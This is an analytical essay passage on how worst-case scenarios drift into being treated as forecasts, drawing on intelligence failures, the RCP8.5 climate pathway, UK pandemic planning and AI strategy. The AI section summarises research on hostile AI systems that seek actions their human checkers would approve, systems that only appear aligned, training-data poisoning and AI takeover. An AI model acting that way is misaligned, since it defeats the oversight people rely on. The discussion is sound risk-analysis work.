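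Other inquiries followed disasters in which officials had dismissed a scenario as unlikely. On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli military intelligence had considered war improbable because it believed that Egypt wouldn't fight without aircraft able to strike Israeli airfields and that Syria wouldn't fight without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, blamed intelligence chiefs for clinging to this idea. The idea had been sound at first, but President Sadat of Egypt had decided in late 1972 to go to war without the aircraft. In the spring of 1973 Israel had also prepared for an attack that never came, which strengthened the reputation of those who thought war unlikely.

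In this case, people came to treat a reassuring premise as fact. This shows that a premise can go unquestioned without being alarming, so resolving never to plan for the worst would not protect an official from this kind of error.

In the summer of 2001 the American agencies expected a major terrorist attack but, as McLaughlin recalled, knew nothing specific about its timing or targets. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September blamed, among other things, a failure of imagination. It noted that the CIA's counterterrorism analysts had not analyzed how terrorists might use a hijacked aircraft as a weapon. A scenario exercise like the one that went wrong in Britain a year later might have helped. The Senate committee thought that criticism of the agencies after the attacks had probably made analysts more willing to believe the worst about Iraq.

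Scoring many forecasts, whether or not anything went wrong, is a better test of whether analysts generally exaggerate. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared the probabilities in 1,514 forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from Canadian intelligence reports written over about six years by analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa.

The forecasts had good *discrimination*, which means that the analysts gave much higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. They also had good *calibration*, which means that events given a probability of 80%, for example, happened about 80% of the time. Most of the remaining error came from underconfidence. Events the analysts thought likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. This bias was stronger in the harder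 forecasts and in those that mattered more for policy.

This is good evidence that intelligence analysts don't habitually present guesses as certainties. But they may still overstate tail scenarios. If events they put at 20% happen only 10% of the time, they have overestimated the probability, even though the cause is caution about their own judgement rather than attachment to a scenario.

The Canadian analysts also had unusually favourable conditions. Their unit required them to put numbers on their forecasts, which makes it harder for "possibly" to turn into "probably" between drafts. Mandel and Barnes could score only forecasts whose outcomes eventually became clear, whereas the main question about Iraq concerned a hidden stockpile, and analysts might have waited years without learning whether they were right. Scoring forecasts also doesn't measure what readers took away from them. In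 2002, other people left out many of the Iraq analysts' warnings when they turned long papers into summaries and public statements.

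## Worst-case scenarios in climate research and emergency planning

Climate researchers publish their assumptions, whereas the Iraq inquiries relied on secret papers that few outsiders have read. Anyone can therefore trace how thousands of researchers used one high-end scenario, RCP8.5. Its designers wanted to know what very high greenhouse gas emissions would do to the climate. Within a few years, many other researchers were calling it "business as usual", which most readers take to mean what will happen if nothing changes.

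### How RCP8.5 came about

A climate model calculates how the atmosphere and oceans respond to greenhouse gases, but it can't predict how much coal people will burn, so energy modellers combine assumptions about population, economic growth and technology into *emissions scenarios*. Climate modellers simulate only a few of these scenarios, because each run takes an enormous amount of computing power.

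By the late 2000s the existing scenarios were out of date, and climate modellers needed new ones sooner than energy modellers could write them from scratch. *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) describes how they chose four pathways from the published literature so that climate modelling could begin at once, and planned to add the social and economic detail later. They called these the Representative Concentration Pathways, or RCPs. The four are named RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5 after their *radiative forcing* in 2100, the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences trap, in watts per square metre.

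RCP8.5 was deliberately high, with greater forcing than about 90% of the published scenarios that assumed no climate policy. An extreme pathway is useful to climate modellers because a large change is easier to distinguish from natural variation. RCP8.5 also resembled the highest scenarios in earlier reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, so scientists could compare new results with old ones. Neither advantage depends on the scenario being likely, and its designers wrote that they attached no likelihood to any of the four RCP scenarios.

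The 90% figure comes from a count of published scenarios, so it reflects which scenarios researchers chose to explore. Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* that it doesn't imply a 10% chance that RCP8.5 would come true, because researchers don't design scenarios to be equally likely. If one team published 50 more high-emissions scenarios tomorrow, RCP8.5 would fall to a lower percentile without becoming any more likely.

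The percentile also covers only futures without climate policy. Hausfather cites a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 about a 5% chance among such futures. Someone who saw a 20% chance of no climate policy, and who thought emissions couldn't get so high otherwise, would have to put RCP8.5 at about 1% overall.

### How a high case became "business as usual"

Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, trace the use of "business as usual" in climate research to the first IPCC report, in 1990. They connect the phrase with cost-benefit analysis, in which analysts compare a proposed policy with a *baseline*, the most likely future without that policy. "Business as usual" can therefore mean either a world with no new climate policy or the expected case.

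In the late 1990s, researchers developing an earlier set of emissions scenarios argued about whether to include probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider wanted them because policy analysts would otherwise have to guess. Other researchers replied that nobody can estimate the likelihood of an emissions path a century ahead, and that publishing a number would imply otherwise. In 2000 the IPCC published the scenarios without likelihoods and emphasised four of them, an even number, so that nobody would treat a middle one as the best guess.

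Users of RCP8.5 made their own assumptions about its likelihood, much as Schneider had feared. In their 2011 paper on the scenario, the energy modeller Keywan Riahi and colleagues called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning that it lay at the high end of the range of scenarios without climate policy. Other researchers dropped "high-emission" and kept "business as usual". Riahi later told Hausfather that the paper should have been clearer.

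The mix of pathways also encouraged the mistake. Only RCP8.5 came from a model run without climate policy, so researchers who wanted to compare a world with policy to one without it had to use RCP8.5 for the world without. The pathways' designers had warned against this comparison, because each pathway came from a different model with its own assumptions about population and technology. According to *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios* (Pielke, 2026), the 2018 US National Climate Assessment made the comparison anyway, treating RCP8.5 as the reference case and RCP4.5 as the result of successful policy.

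Researchers studying the effects of climate change on crops, wildlife and health then took temperatures and rainfall from the climate models, and had little reason to read the energy literature. This is a case of uncertainty absorption, since they received the warming figures without the assumptions about coal. Glen Peters, a climate researcher in Norway, told Hausfather that only a "vanishingly small number" of modellers understood why the RCPs existed.

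*Projecting potential distribution of Eucryptorrhynchus scrobiculatus Motschulsky and E. brandti (Harold)*, a 2017 study of where two weevil species might live later this century, is a clear example of drift from worst case to expected case. It acknowledges having scant evidence about emissions but still concludes that RCP8.5 was business as usual "and perhaps the most likely" scenario. A 2020 review, *How will air quality effects on human health, crops and ecosystems change*, is more ambiguous. It calls RCP8.5 "a business as usual scenario" with continued reliance on fossil fuels and no specific climate policies. That is defensible as a description of the scenario's contents, but readers can easily mistake it for a forecast.

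Other researchers used the same scenario without treating it as the expected case. *Associations Between Simulated Future Changes in Climate, Air Quality, and Human Health* (2021) modelled only RCP8.5 because there was enough computing power for just one emissions scenario. The paper states in one sentence that this choice implied no judgement about the scenario's likelihood, and that the most likely emissions path was probably lower even without any climate policy.

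Pielke and Ritchie compare the last stage to a game of telephone, in which press offices, journalists and campaigners turned conditional projections into claims of imminent catastrophe. Their evidence is weaker here, because they describe the process without measuring how often it happened. Pielke adds that RCP8.5 produced the most striking results, which appealed to journal editors and reporters, but he and Ritchie don't think anyone had to act in bad faith for this to happen.

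By then RCP8.5 was common in major climate assessments. Pielke reports that it accounted for more than half of all mentions of the RCPs in the 2018 US assessment and nearly 60% in an IPCC report on the oceans and ice. *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022) found that RCP8.5 and its successor made up about half of all scenario mentions in the impact volumes of the IPCC's last two major assessments. An official who used these counts to judge what scientists expected would have been wrong.

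### How many papers got it wrong

Hausfather's 2019 estimate is that "hundreds" of papers used the label "business as usual". Much larger numbers also circulate, but they count papers that used the scenario for any purpose:

| Period | Papers | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2020 | Almost 17,000 | RCP8.5 |
| January 2020 to mid-June 2021 | More than 8,500 | RCP8.5 or its successor |
| Up to early 2024 | More than 45,000 | RCP8.5 |

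The middle figure is from Pielke and Ritchie, and the other two are from Pielke (2024), in *The Unstoppable Momentum of Outdated Science*. Such totals would include both the careful health study and the weevil study. They show how far a mislabelled scenario could spread, but not how many authors believed the label.

Pielke and Ritchie compare the misuse of climate scenarios to a scandal in cancer research, in which scientists published almost 900 papers on skin cancer cells that they had mistaken for breast cancer cells. They call the misuse of scenarios one of the most significant failures of scientific integrity this century. Several scientists objected in *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, a set of letters in the autumn 2021 *Issues in Science and Technology*. In one letter, NASA scientists called the comparison absurd, because a paper can mention RCP8.5 without its results depending on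 the scenario being realistic.

They are right about some studies. A study of what happens to rainfall when the world is 2°C warmer can use the part of an RCP8.5 run in which warming passes 2°C, and it matters little that the run later reaches 4°C. But a study of flood damage in 2090 does depend on the scenario, and a city that built its defences around the result could waste a lot of money. To find out how common the second kind of study is, someone would have to read a random sample of the papers. About 400 would be enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points.

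Two other correspondents, Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, defended the label. They argued that "business as usual" was an accurate, if imprecise, name for RCP8.5 because the scenario describes a world that keeps relying on fossil fuels and has no climate policy. They also thought that warnings about such a world had helped bring about the policies that made it unlikely. Their defence works for only one of the phrase's two meanings, and an author can't control which one a reader has in mind. Another letter writer, a climate scientist who was using RCP8.5 at the time, agreed that the community should drop the wording.

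Pielke and Ritchie hold the IPCC responsible for the "business as usual" label, while the NASA scientists wrote that recent IPCC reports didn't use it. The University of Hamburg's *RCP-8.5* quotes the IPCC's 2022 report, which describes high-end scenarios as useful for exploring risks but advises against presenting them as business as usual.

### Was RCP8.5 ever plausible?

When energy modellers published RCP8.5 in 2011, global emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and clean energy was expensive, so a future full of coal didn't seem absurd. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that the scenario was exceptionally unlikely because it required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100.

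The best-known criticism came in January 2020, when Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* that people should stop treating the worst case for warming as the most likely outcome. They thought RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year. Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied in *PNAS* that August. They argued that warming depends on total carbon dioxide emissions, and that RCP8.5 matched the actual total for 2005 to 2020 to within 1%. They also considered it the best match for emissions through midcentury under the policies of the time.

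Their figure is real evidence about the past but only weak evidence about 2100. The four pathways all began in 2005 and had little time to separate by 2020, so a close fit with one is not strong evidence against the others. A running total also responds slowly, so if emissions match a scenario for ten years and then level off, the total will still look close for several more years. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, report that emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and have since stayed closer to RCP4.5.

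Estimates of the chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by the end of the century vary widely. Hausfather mentions a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus that put it at 35%. Sarofim and colleagues combined 10,000 emissions paths, based on experts' forecasts, with about 1,000 versions of a simple climate model. They found a chance of about 0.5% that radiative forcing exceeds 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100.

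But they also found only about a 0.03% chance that *emissions* in 2100 would exceed those of RCP8.5's successor. Forcing that high was more likely than emissions that high because forests, oceans and wetlands may respond to warming in ways that leave more greenhouse gas in the air. The chance of forcing passing 8.5 watts per square metre rises to about 7% by 2150 and 20% by 2300. A scenario that is a poor guide to how much coal people will burn can therefore be a better guide to how bad the climate might eventually become.

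Sarofim and colleagues see three sound uses for a high scenario. It lets researchers estimate the damage from each extra degree of warming across a wide range. It can stand in for the climate after 2100, when most model runs stop. And it helps governments think about outcomes that are improbable but very harmful. Burgess and colleagues agree that people should study catastrophic scenarios, but think that the attention given to implausible ones leaves too little for the rest. Both positions are compatible with the rule that a high scenario can be worth studying at a probability of 0.5%, provided that readers know the probability.

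### Retirement and its political uses

In April 2026 the scientists who coordinate the scenarios for the next IPCC assessment dropped the very high emissions pathway. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, write that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible". They cite the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions.

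Their new "High" scenario has emissions "as high as plausible" and assumes that governments undo existing policies. They again decline to give probabilities, because researchers disagree about the judgements needed to estimate them, but they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. They also point out that their judgements of plausibility assume that climate change does no damage to the economy or to people. All the scenarios leave out this damage because other researchers will calculate it later. The omission matters most in the High scenario, where the damage would be greatest.

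The final scenarios came out on 1 September. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, used a simple climate model to estimate the warming in each, compared with the late 19th century:

| Scenario | Warming by 2100 | 5% to 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (retired) | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| High | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| Medium (policies frozen as of 2025) | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| Very low | 1.6°C | 1.1–2.5°C |

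The seven scenarios are now named for their emissions, and none is a no-policy baseline or is labelled "business as usual". Medium, which continues current policies, is the scenario most likely to be misread next. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn readers not to consider it the most likely scenario, and Hausfather admits that treating it as a forecast may be tempting.

President Donald Trump soon used the change for a political attack, posting on 16 May 2026 that the UN's top climate committee had "just admitted" that its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC neither created nor retired RCP8.5, and that a scenario isn't a prediction. The White House had been more accurate in an executive order of May 2025, which described RCP8.5 as a worst case and noted that scientists had warned against presenting it as likely. Trump's post made sense only to people who thought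 RCP8.5 had been a forecast, and many of them had reason to think so because it had been loosely labelled for years.

Supporters of climate policy have also used the old scenario. In June 2026, the European Commission's *5 things you should know about climate scenarios* presented the scenario's retirement as a sign that the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, was working. Pielke quotes the text agreed at the COP30 climate summit in 2025, in which governments measured progress from an expected warming of "more than 4°C according to some projections". Measuring from the worst case makes the improvement look larger than it was.

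How much larger depends on where the world would have gone without climate policy, which nobody can know. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, a post from May 2026, suggest using the average of the no-policy scenarios in the IPCC's most recent database, which leads to about 3.5°C by 2100. Two organisations that track energy and climate policy had published similar figures, 3.5°C and 3.6°C, before the Paris Agreement. The Medium scenario stood at 2.8°C in May, so

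3.5°C − 2.8°C = 0.7°C

is their estimate of the progress made through policy and technology. Using RCP8.5 as the starting point would give 1.7°C, more than twice as much. They accept that 0.7°C may be slightly low, because some of the no-policy scenarios already include the fall in clean energy prices since 2011.

On this account, Pielke is right that RCP8.5 was never where the world was heading, and the Commission is right that policy has helped. But retiring a scenario doesn't rule out the temperatures people associated with it, because warming also depends on how sensitive the climate is and how much carbon dioxide stays in the air. Even in the Medium scenario, Hausfather finds about a 3% chance of 4°C by 2100 and a 25% chance by 2150. In the High scenario, there is about a 60% chance of passing 4°C by 2150 and about a 20% chance of passing 5°C.

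### The reasonable worst case in Britain

RCP8.5's developers did not intend it as a planning target, but British governments have told emergency planners to prepare for a worst case. For each risk in its national assessment, from floods to terrorist attacks, the government describes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*. The National Risk Register, the public version of the assessment, defines this as the worst plausible form of the risk after officials exclude highly unlikely variations. The scenario gives hospitals, councils and power companies the same figures to plan with, and the exclusion limits what they should spend.

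Bratman's cautious construction planner used the same method, which suits decisions about capacity. A council with enough mortuary space for a severe winter will also have enough for a mild one. But the word "reasonable" is easy to misread here, because people call an expectation reasonable when they think it is probably right.

The swine flu pandemic of 2009 shows both the value of the method and the risk of misunderstanding. In July, with little data on the new virus, the Department of Health told the National Health Service to plan for up to 30% of the population falling ill and up to 0.35% of those people dying. In a country of about 62 million, that gives

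62 million × 0.30 × 0.0035 ≈ 65,000 deaths

At a death rate of 0.1%, the low end of the range that officials considered, the total would have been about 19,000 deaths. Newspapers put the planning figure of 65,000 in their headlines. Doctors had recorded 457 deaths by the following March, so anyone who read the planning figure as a forecast overestimated deaths by a factor of more than 140.

The plan could have been sound even though the toll was low. Early in an outbreak, doctors see the sickest patients and miss many mild cases, which makes a disease look deadlier than it is. Dame Deirdre Hine, who led the official review in 2010, judged the response proportionate and effective. Officials also lowered the worst case as evidence came in, to 19,000 deaths in September and 1,000 in October, whereas climate researchers took 15 years to retire their highest pathway. Even so, a committee of MPs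 complained in 2011 about sensational reporting of the projected deaths, and urged the government to tell the public about the most probable scenario as well as the worst case.

### Ready for flu, unready for Covid

A more serious problem appeared in 2020. The 2017 edition of the National Risk Register had two relevant entries. The entry for pandemic flu described up to half the population falling ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people dying. The entry for a new infectious disease described several thousand people falling ill and up to 100 dying. Covid-19 was a new infectious disease that spread like pandemic flu, and it eventually killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

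The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had written the main pandemic strategy in 2011 for flu. They assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so they concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the dead. The government had no system ready for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and no plan for locking down the country. The Inquiry also found that officials had relied too heavily on a single reasonable worst-case scenario, and recommended that they assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk.

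The flu scenario's details mattered more than its severity. At 750,000 deaths, it was several times worse than what happened. But flu usually spreads too fast for contact tracing to contain it, whereas several Asian countries slowed Covid-19 considerably by finding and isolating cases early. Psychologists' experiments on explanation suggest why planners might miss this difference. A *focal scenario*, the one scenario that a task or document asks people to think through, directs their attention to whatever would matter if it came true. The flu scenario led planners to ask about beds, antiviral drugs and mortuaries.

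The planners had reasons to focus on flu. It had caused four pandemics since 1918, while the coronaviruses behind the SARS and MERS outbreaks had killed fewer than 2,000 people between them. They also expected that the 2011 strategy could be adapted to a disease such as SARS. The Inquiry, which had the advantage of hindsight, accepted that giving priority to flu was understandable but objected that planners had effectively excluded other diseases. Officials had already considered a coronavirus outbreak in a small 2016 exercise on MERS.

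British planners could have made this mistake without thinking a severe flu pandemic was likely, and the Inquiry's findings don't depend on their having thought so. They could have given it an accurate probability of a few percent a year and still have had no way to trace contacts in March 2020. The weevil study, by contrast, got the likelihood itself wrong. A clear statement that RCP8.5 was improbable would have corrected that error, but a similar statement about flu would not have increased Britain's testing capacity.

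Adding scenarios, as the Inquiry recommends, addresses the gap in Britain's plans but doesn't prevent a worst case from becoming the expected case. Climate researchers had four pathways to choose from, and many still treated the highest as the expected case.

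## Why AI strategists assume an early or hostile case

Like the designers of RCP8.5, AI strategists have several reasons for basing their work on a bad scenario. Some are evidence that things will go badly, while others would hold even if the scenario were very unlikely. Readers need to know which kind of reason an author has in mind to tell how likely the author thinks the scenario is.

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris lists six reasons for assuming the worst case. He wrote the list because he noticed that he had been mixing up two of them. Most of the six fall under one of two questions from Mary Phuong: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to focus on worlds where they do.

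### Reasons to believe that things will go badly

One reason to expect the worst case is that a hostile AI system would search for it. Suppose ten clever people check every action that the system proposes. If it is more capable than they are, it will look for a harmful action that they would approve. Such actions may be very rare, but their rarity offers little protection against a system that is searching for them. If someone called the danger far-fetched, Shlegeris would agree that the action is strange but reply that a powerful process is selecting for actions like it.

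But this argument applies only if the system is hostile. Suppose the system has a 5% chance of being hostile, and the checkers would miss a hostile system's attack 90% of the time. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. Worst-case thinking about the adversary supports the 90% miss rate, but the 5% chance of hostility needs separate evidence.

Another reason comes from some researchers' argument that training can produce more kinds of AI system that only appear to share their designers' goals than kinds that really do. The danger then depends on how common such systems are, because no adversary is choosing among them. Shlegeris points out that if half the systems that training might produce were safe, people would have a 50% chance of surviving. A hostile AI choosing among actions would pick a harmful one every time, even if half were safe. He had mixed up these two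 reasons for assuming the worst. Anyone who assumes the worst because they think most possible systems are bad is making a claim about likelihood and has to defend it.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested adding the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their own plans. This is also evidence, but of a general kind. It justifies lowering the odds that a safety plan will work, though it doesn't make any particular disaster likely. It could even count against an early date, because AI companies may be too optimistic about their own plans too.

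### Reasons to focus on a bad case

The other reasons concern where to put effort. Researchers sometimes assume a hard case because a solution to it will also work in easier ones, as cryptographers do when they assume someone reads every message. Shlegeris's example is a safety method designed as if nobody could inspect the inside of an AI system. The designers may well expect to have inspection tools, but they want a method that works without them.

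That lets them conclude that their method would be enough, but not that anyone will need it. Their assumptions may also make the problem impossible to solve. And even if a technical method that works in the hard case also works in easier ones, a policy may not. The science ministry's crash programme, for example, suited the hard case but did harm in the easy one.

A further reason is leverage. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success rises along an S-shaped *logistic curve* as progress on AI safety catches up with the difficulty of the problem. When the chance of success is p, the slope of the curve is

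p × (1 − p)

The slope is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so a little extra progress helps about 25 times as much when success and failure are equally likely as when either is nearly certain. Many prominent researchers put the risk of catastrophe well below 50%, so they can do the most good in worlds worse than they expect. By the same argument, someone who puts the risk above 50% should focus on worlds better than they expect.

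The slope measures only leverage, not how likely each world is. Suppose an analyst thinks that AI is either easy to make safe, with a 2% risk of catastrophe, or hard, with a 50% risk. Work aimed at the hard world would do about 13 times as much good in that world as work aimed at the easy world would do in the easy one. If work helps only in the world it is aimed at, the analyst should choose the hard world when its probability is above about 7%, and the easy world otherwise.

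Shlegeris calls his remaining reason "Murphyjitsu", after Murphy's law that whatever can go wrong will. He doesn't think it very likely that a terrorist will join the staff who label an AI system's training data and poison it. But he can imagine perhaps 100 dangers that are about equally plausible, and thinks some people should try to remove them all. This reason is relevant to both of Phuong's questions. If each of 100 dangers had an independent 0.1% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be less than 10%. At 1% each, it would be 63%, but the chance of the terrorist poisoning the data would still be only 1%.

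*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) is a similar exercise. It assumes failure by 2030 and lists ways it could have happened, including catastrophic cyberattacks, AI systems disempowering people, and a small group taking control of a democracy. Someone can use such a list to look for missing safeguards without having a view on how likely failure is.

Even a correct claim about risk can mislead people about likelihood. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Greenblatt defended focusing on desperate, pessimistic worlds because "that's where a lot of the risk lives". Most of the risk can come from a scenario that probably won't happen. In the adviser's memo, S accounts for 8 of the 12.5 percentage points of risk that a government takes over an AI company. If we learned that a takeover had happened, the probability that S was true would be

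P(S|X) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64

Before we learn that, S still has a probability of 10%. *What timelines to act on* (Delaney, 2026) applies the same reasoning to dates. If the overall risk is low, most of it may come from unusually early AI, and the typical disaster might happen on a date by which AI had only a 20% chance of arriving. People who study disasters will therefore spend much of their time on early AI, and they could easily mistake its share of the risk for its probability.

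### Assuming that AI arrives soon

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed *nearcasting*, a method of answering strategic questions about *transformative AI* by assuming that it arrives in a world much like today's. Transformative AI is AI that could dramatically speed up science and technology. One version of nearcasting assumes that such AI arrives soon and that companies build it with methods like the current ones.

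His problem was that an action that helps under one theory of the future may do harm under another. Fixing the scenario lets people reach some answer, then ask how the real future might differ and what that would change. He imagined a company called Magma that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without a rival releasing a similar one first.

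Karnofsky also thought the early case had unusually high stakes, because people would have little time to react and would benefit most from having thought about it in advance. He thought analysts who repeated the exercise every few years could learn from how their conclusions changed, though he didn't consider this a good way to learn.

None of this implies that AI will arrive soon. In writing from the same period, he put the chance of transformative AI within about 15 years at more than 10%, and said only that its arrival within ten years didn't seem out of the question. He also expected a more gradual transition than the one in the Magma story, where transformative AI arrives extremely suddenly, in a world that has changed little.

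The method could still encourage drift in two ways. Karnofsky warned readers that he would leave out caveats he would normally include, so he would write that making AI safe "is difficult" when he meant that it was difficult in the scenario he found easiest to picture. Anyone who quotes such a sentence without the warning presents a supposition as a forecast. He also chose the scenario partly because it was easy to imagine, and the experiment on imagining a disease suggests that scenarios that are easy to picture may also be easy to believe.

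### Is early AI the higher-leverage case?

People who focus on early AI often say that fewer others are preparing for it and that the danger is greater. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor examined this argument in a January 2026 research note for Forethought. They compared scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, today's leading American companies would probably still be ahead, and progress would then be very rapid. In the 2045 scenario, China would be about as likely as the United States to lead, and progress would probably be slower.

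They then distinguished two ways to improve the long-term future. One is to reduce the chance of *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize control from people. The other is to make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup.

Takeover impact = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without takeover

Trajectory impact = improvement in the value of the future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

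The argument for focusing on early AI is usually based only on reducing the chance of takeover. But preventing a takeover achieves less if the future is likely to go badly for some other reason. Assuming no takeover, MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chances of avoiding four other problems and multiplied them. Each percentage is conditional on avoiding the problems in the rows above it.

| Chance of avoiding the problem (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
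|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people control nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Another catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Too few people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People fail to improve their values or to cooperate | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

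Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates for 2027 differ by a factor of almost five, mostly because MacAskill is much more pessimistic about people's values. But the choice between dates depends only on the ratios between each person's estimates, and these are closer. The future is worth 29% more with a 2035 date than a 2027 date on Taylor's figures and 54% more on MacAskill's, which they summarise as 30–50%. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this would reduce the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%, but wouldn't change the order of the dates.

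The early date does worse mainly because a sudden transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely, and the late date mainly because MacAskill and Taylor expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence then. They call several of the numbers guesses and admit that they could have ranked 2027 first with a slightly different model or on another day. They think their more important result is that people should include the value of the future in the comparison at all.

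The early date gives someone trying to prevent takeover more leverage only if they can reduce the risk by 30–50% more than at the later date. If they could cut it by 1 percentage point in 2035, for example, they would need to cut it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before new projects have had time to grow. With more time, funders could train more people and might be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers to do safety research.

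People trying to improve the future in other ways should tentatively focus on later dates, when avoiding takeover is more likely. MacAskill and Taylor are unsure whether such people could achieve more or less then.

### Adding the missing probability

MacAskill and Taylor openly leave aside how likely each date is, so readers can't use their note to decide what to do until they multiply each scenario's leverage by its probability.

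Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by 2 points in the early scenario and 1 point in the middle one. If the future is worth 1 in the early scenario and 1.4 in the middle one, the leverages are 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 1.4 = 1.4. The researcher should prepare for the early scenario only if it is at least 70% as likely as the middle one. A funder who could cut the risk by half a point in the early scenario and 1 point in the middle one would have leverages of 0.5 and 1.4, and should prepare for the early scenario only if it is at least 2.8 times as likely as the middle one.

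The missing probability can change a lot. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering) raises the probability of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little below 30%, while calling these guesses unstable. Suppose the researcher uses this as the probability of the early scenario and gives the middle one 35%. At 15%, the early scenario is only 43% as likely as the middle one, so the researcher should prepare for the middle one. At just under 30%, it is more than 80% as likely, so the researcher should prepare for the early one. The funder should choose the middle scenario in both cases.

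The comparison also has to include what the work would achieve in scenarios it wasn't meant for. MacAskill and Taylor expect research aimed at early AI to build a community that could turn to other problems if AI took longer. Recruiting students, by contrast, would achieve much less if AI arrived in 2027.

Delaney also separates likelihood from impact and lists reasons for and against planning for AI to arrive early. Switching from short-term to long-term plans is easier than the reverse, and the near future is easier to predict. But many people in the field are young and will have more influence later, and some work, such as building a movement, takes years. Delaney thinks the case for planning for an early arrival is a bit stronger, and tentatively suggests using *30th-percentile timelines*, meaning the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving.

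In the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord reproduced, that date falls soon after the end of 2028, well before the median. Planning for it might be right, but if everyone in the field did so, an outsider could easily mistake their planning dates for forecasts. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that, in theory, people should weight their impact at each possible date by how likely that date is.

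### Convenient assumptions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned against the optimistic version of the same error in his 2022 post "Death with Dignity". He thinks AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. People who share that view may be tempted to reason that if their plan can't work, everyone will die anyway, so they might as well assume it will work. Like the argument for leverage, this reasoning directs all effort to worlds where effort could matter.

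Yudkowsky objects that people rarely stop at one such assumption. Each time they meet another unwelcome fact, they assume it away for the same reason, and most of them don't keep count. If a plan needs three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 0.8%. He thinks that if the argument ever justified betting everything on an improbable assumption, it could do so only once.

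He also thinks survival, if it happens, will probably come from unexpected good luck, which people will be able to use if they have kept an accurate picture of their situation. If they have bet on one particular stroke of luck, they may have used up their resources on a plan that never had a chance. Shlegeris advises pessimists to aim at worlds better than they expect, which is compatible with this warning if they remember that those worlds are unlikely and don't stake everything on one way of reaching them.

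Jeffrey Ladish accepted most of this in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply from the same year, but found Yudkowsky's slogan demoralising. His title refers to the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game, and a good player plans around drawing one. Ladish distinguishes assuming something because it is comfortable from working on something that must succeed for humanity to survive. He thinks any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely.

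The break-even probability would then be zero, as it is for the airliner's checklist for landing on water. Commenters on his essay replied that card players know what is in their deck, but nobody knows all the ways AI could turn out well. Someone who wrongly believes there is only one way to survive may take a desperate risk and ruin another chance they hadn't noticed. Being wrong would then do harm, so they do need to know how likely their assumption is.

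## AI scenarios that were read as forecasts

*AI 2027* is the best place to look for drift in AI strategy because its authors published their own probabilities and have kept revising them in public, so anyone can compare what they believed with what others thought they believed. Users of RCP8.5 had to guess how likely that scenario was because its designers attached no likelihood to it. Some readers of *AI 2027* misunderstood how likely its authors thought the scenario was, even though the estimates were available to them.

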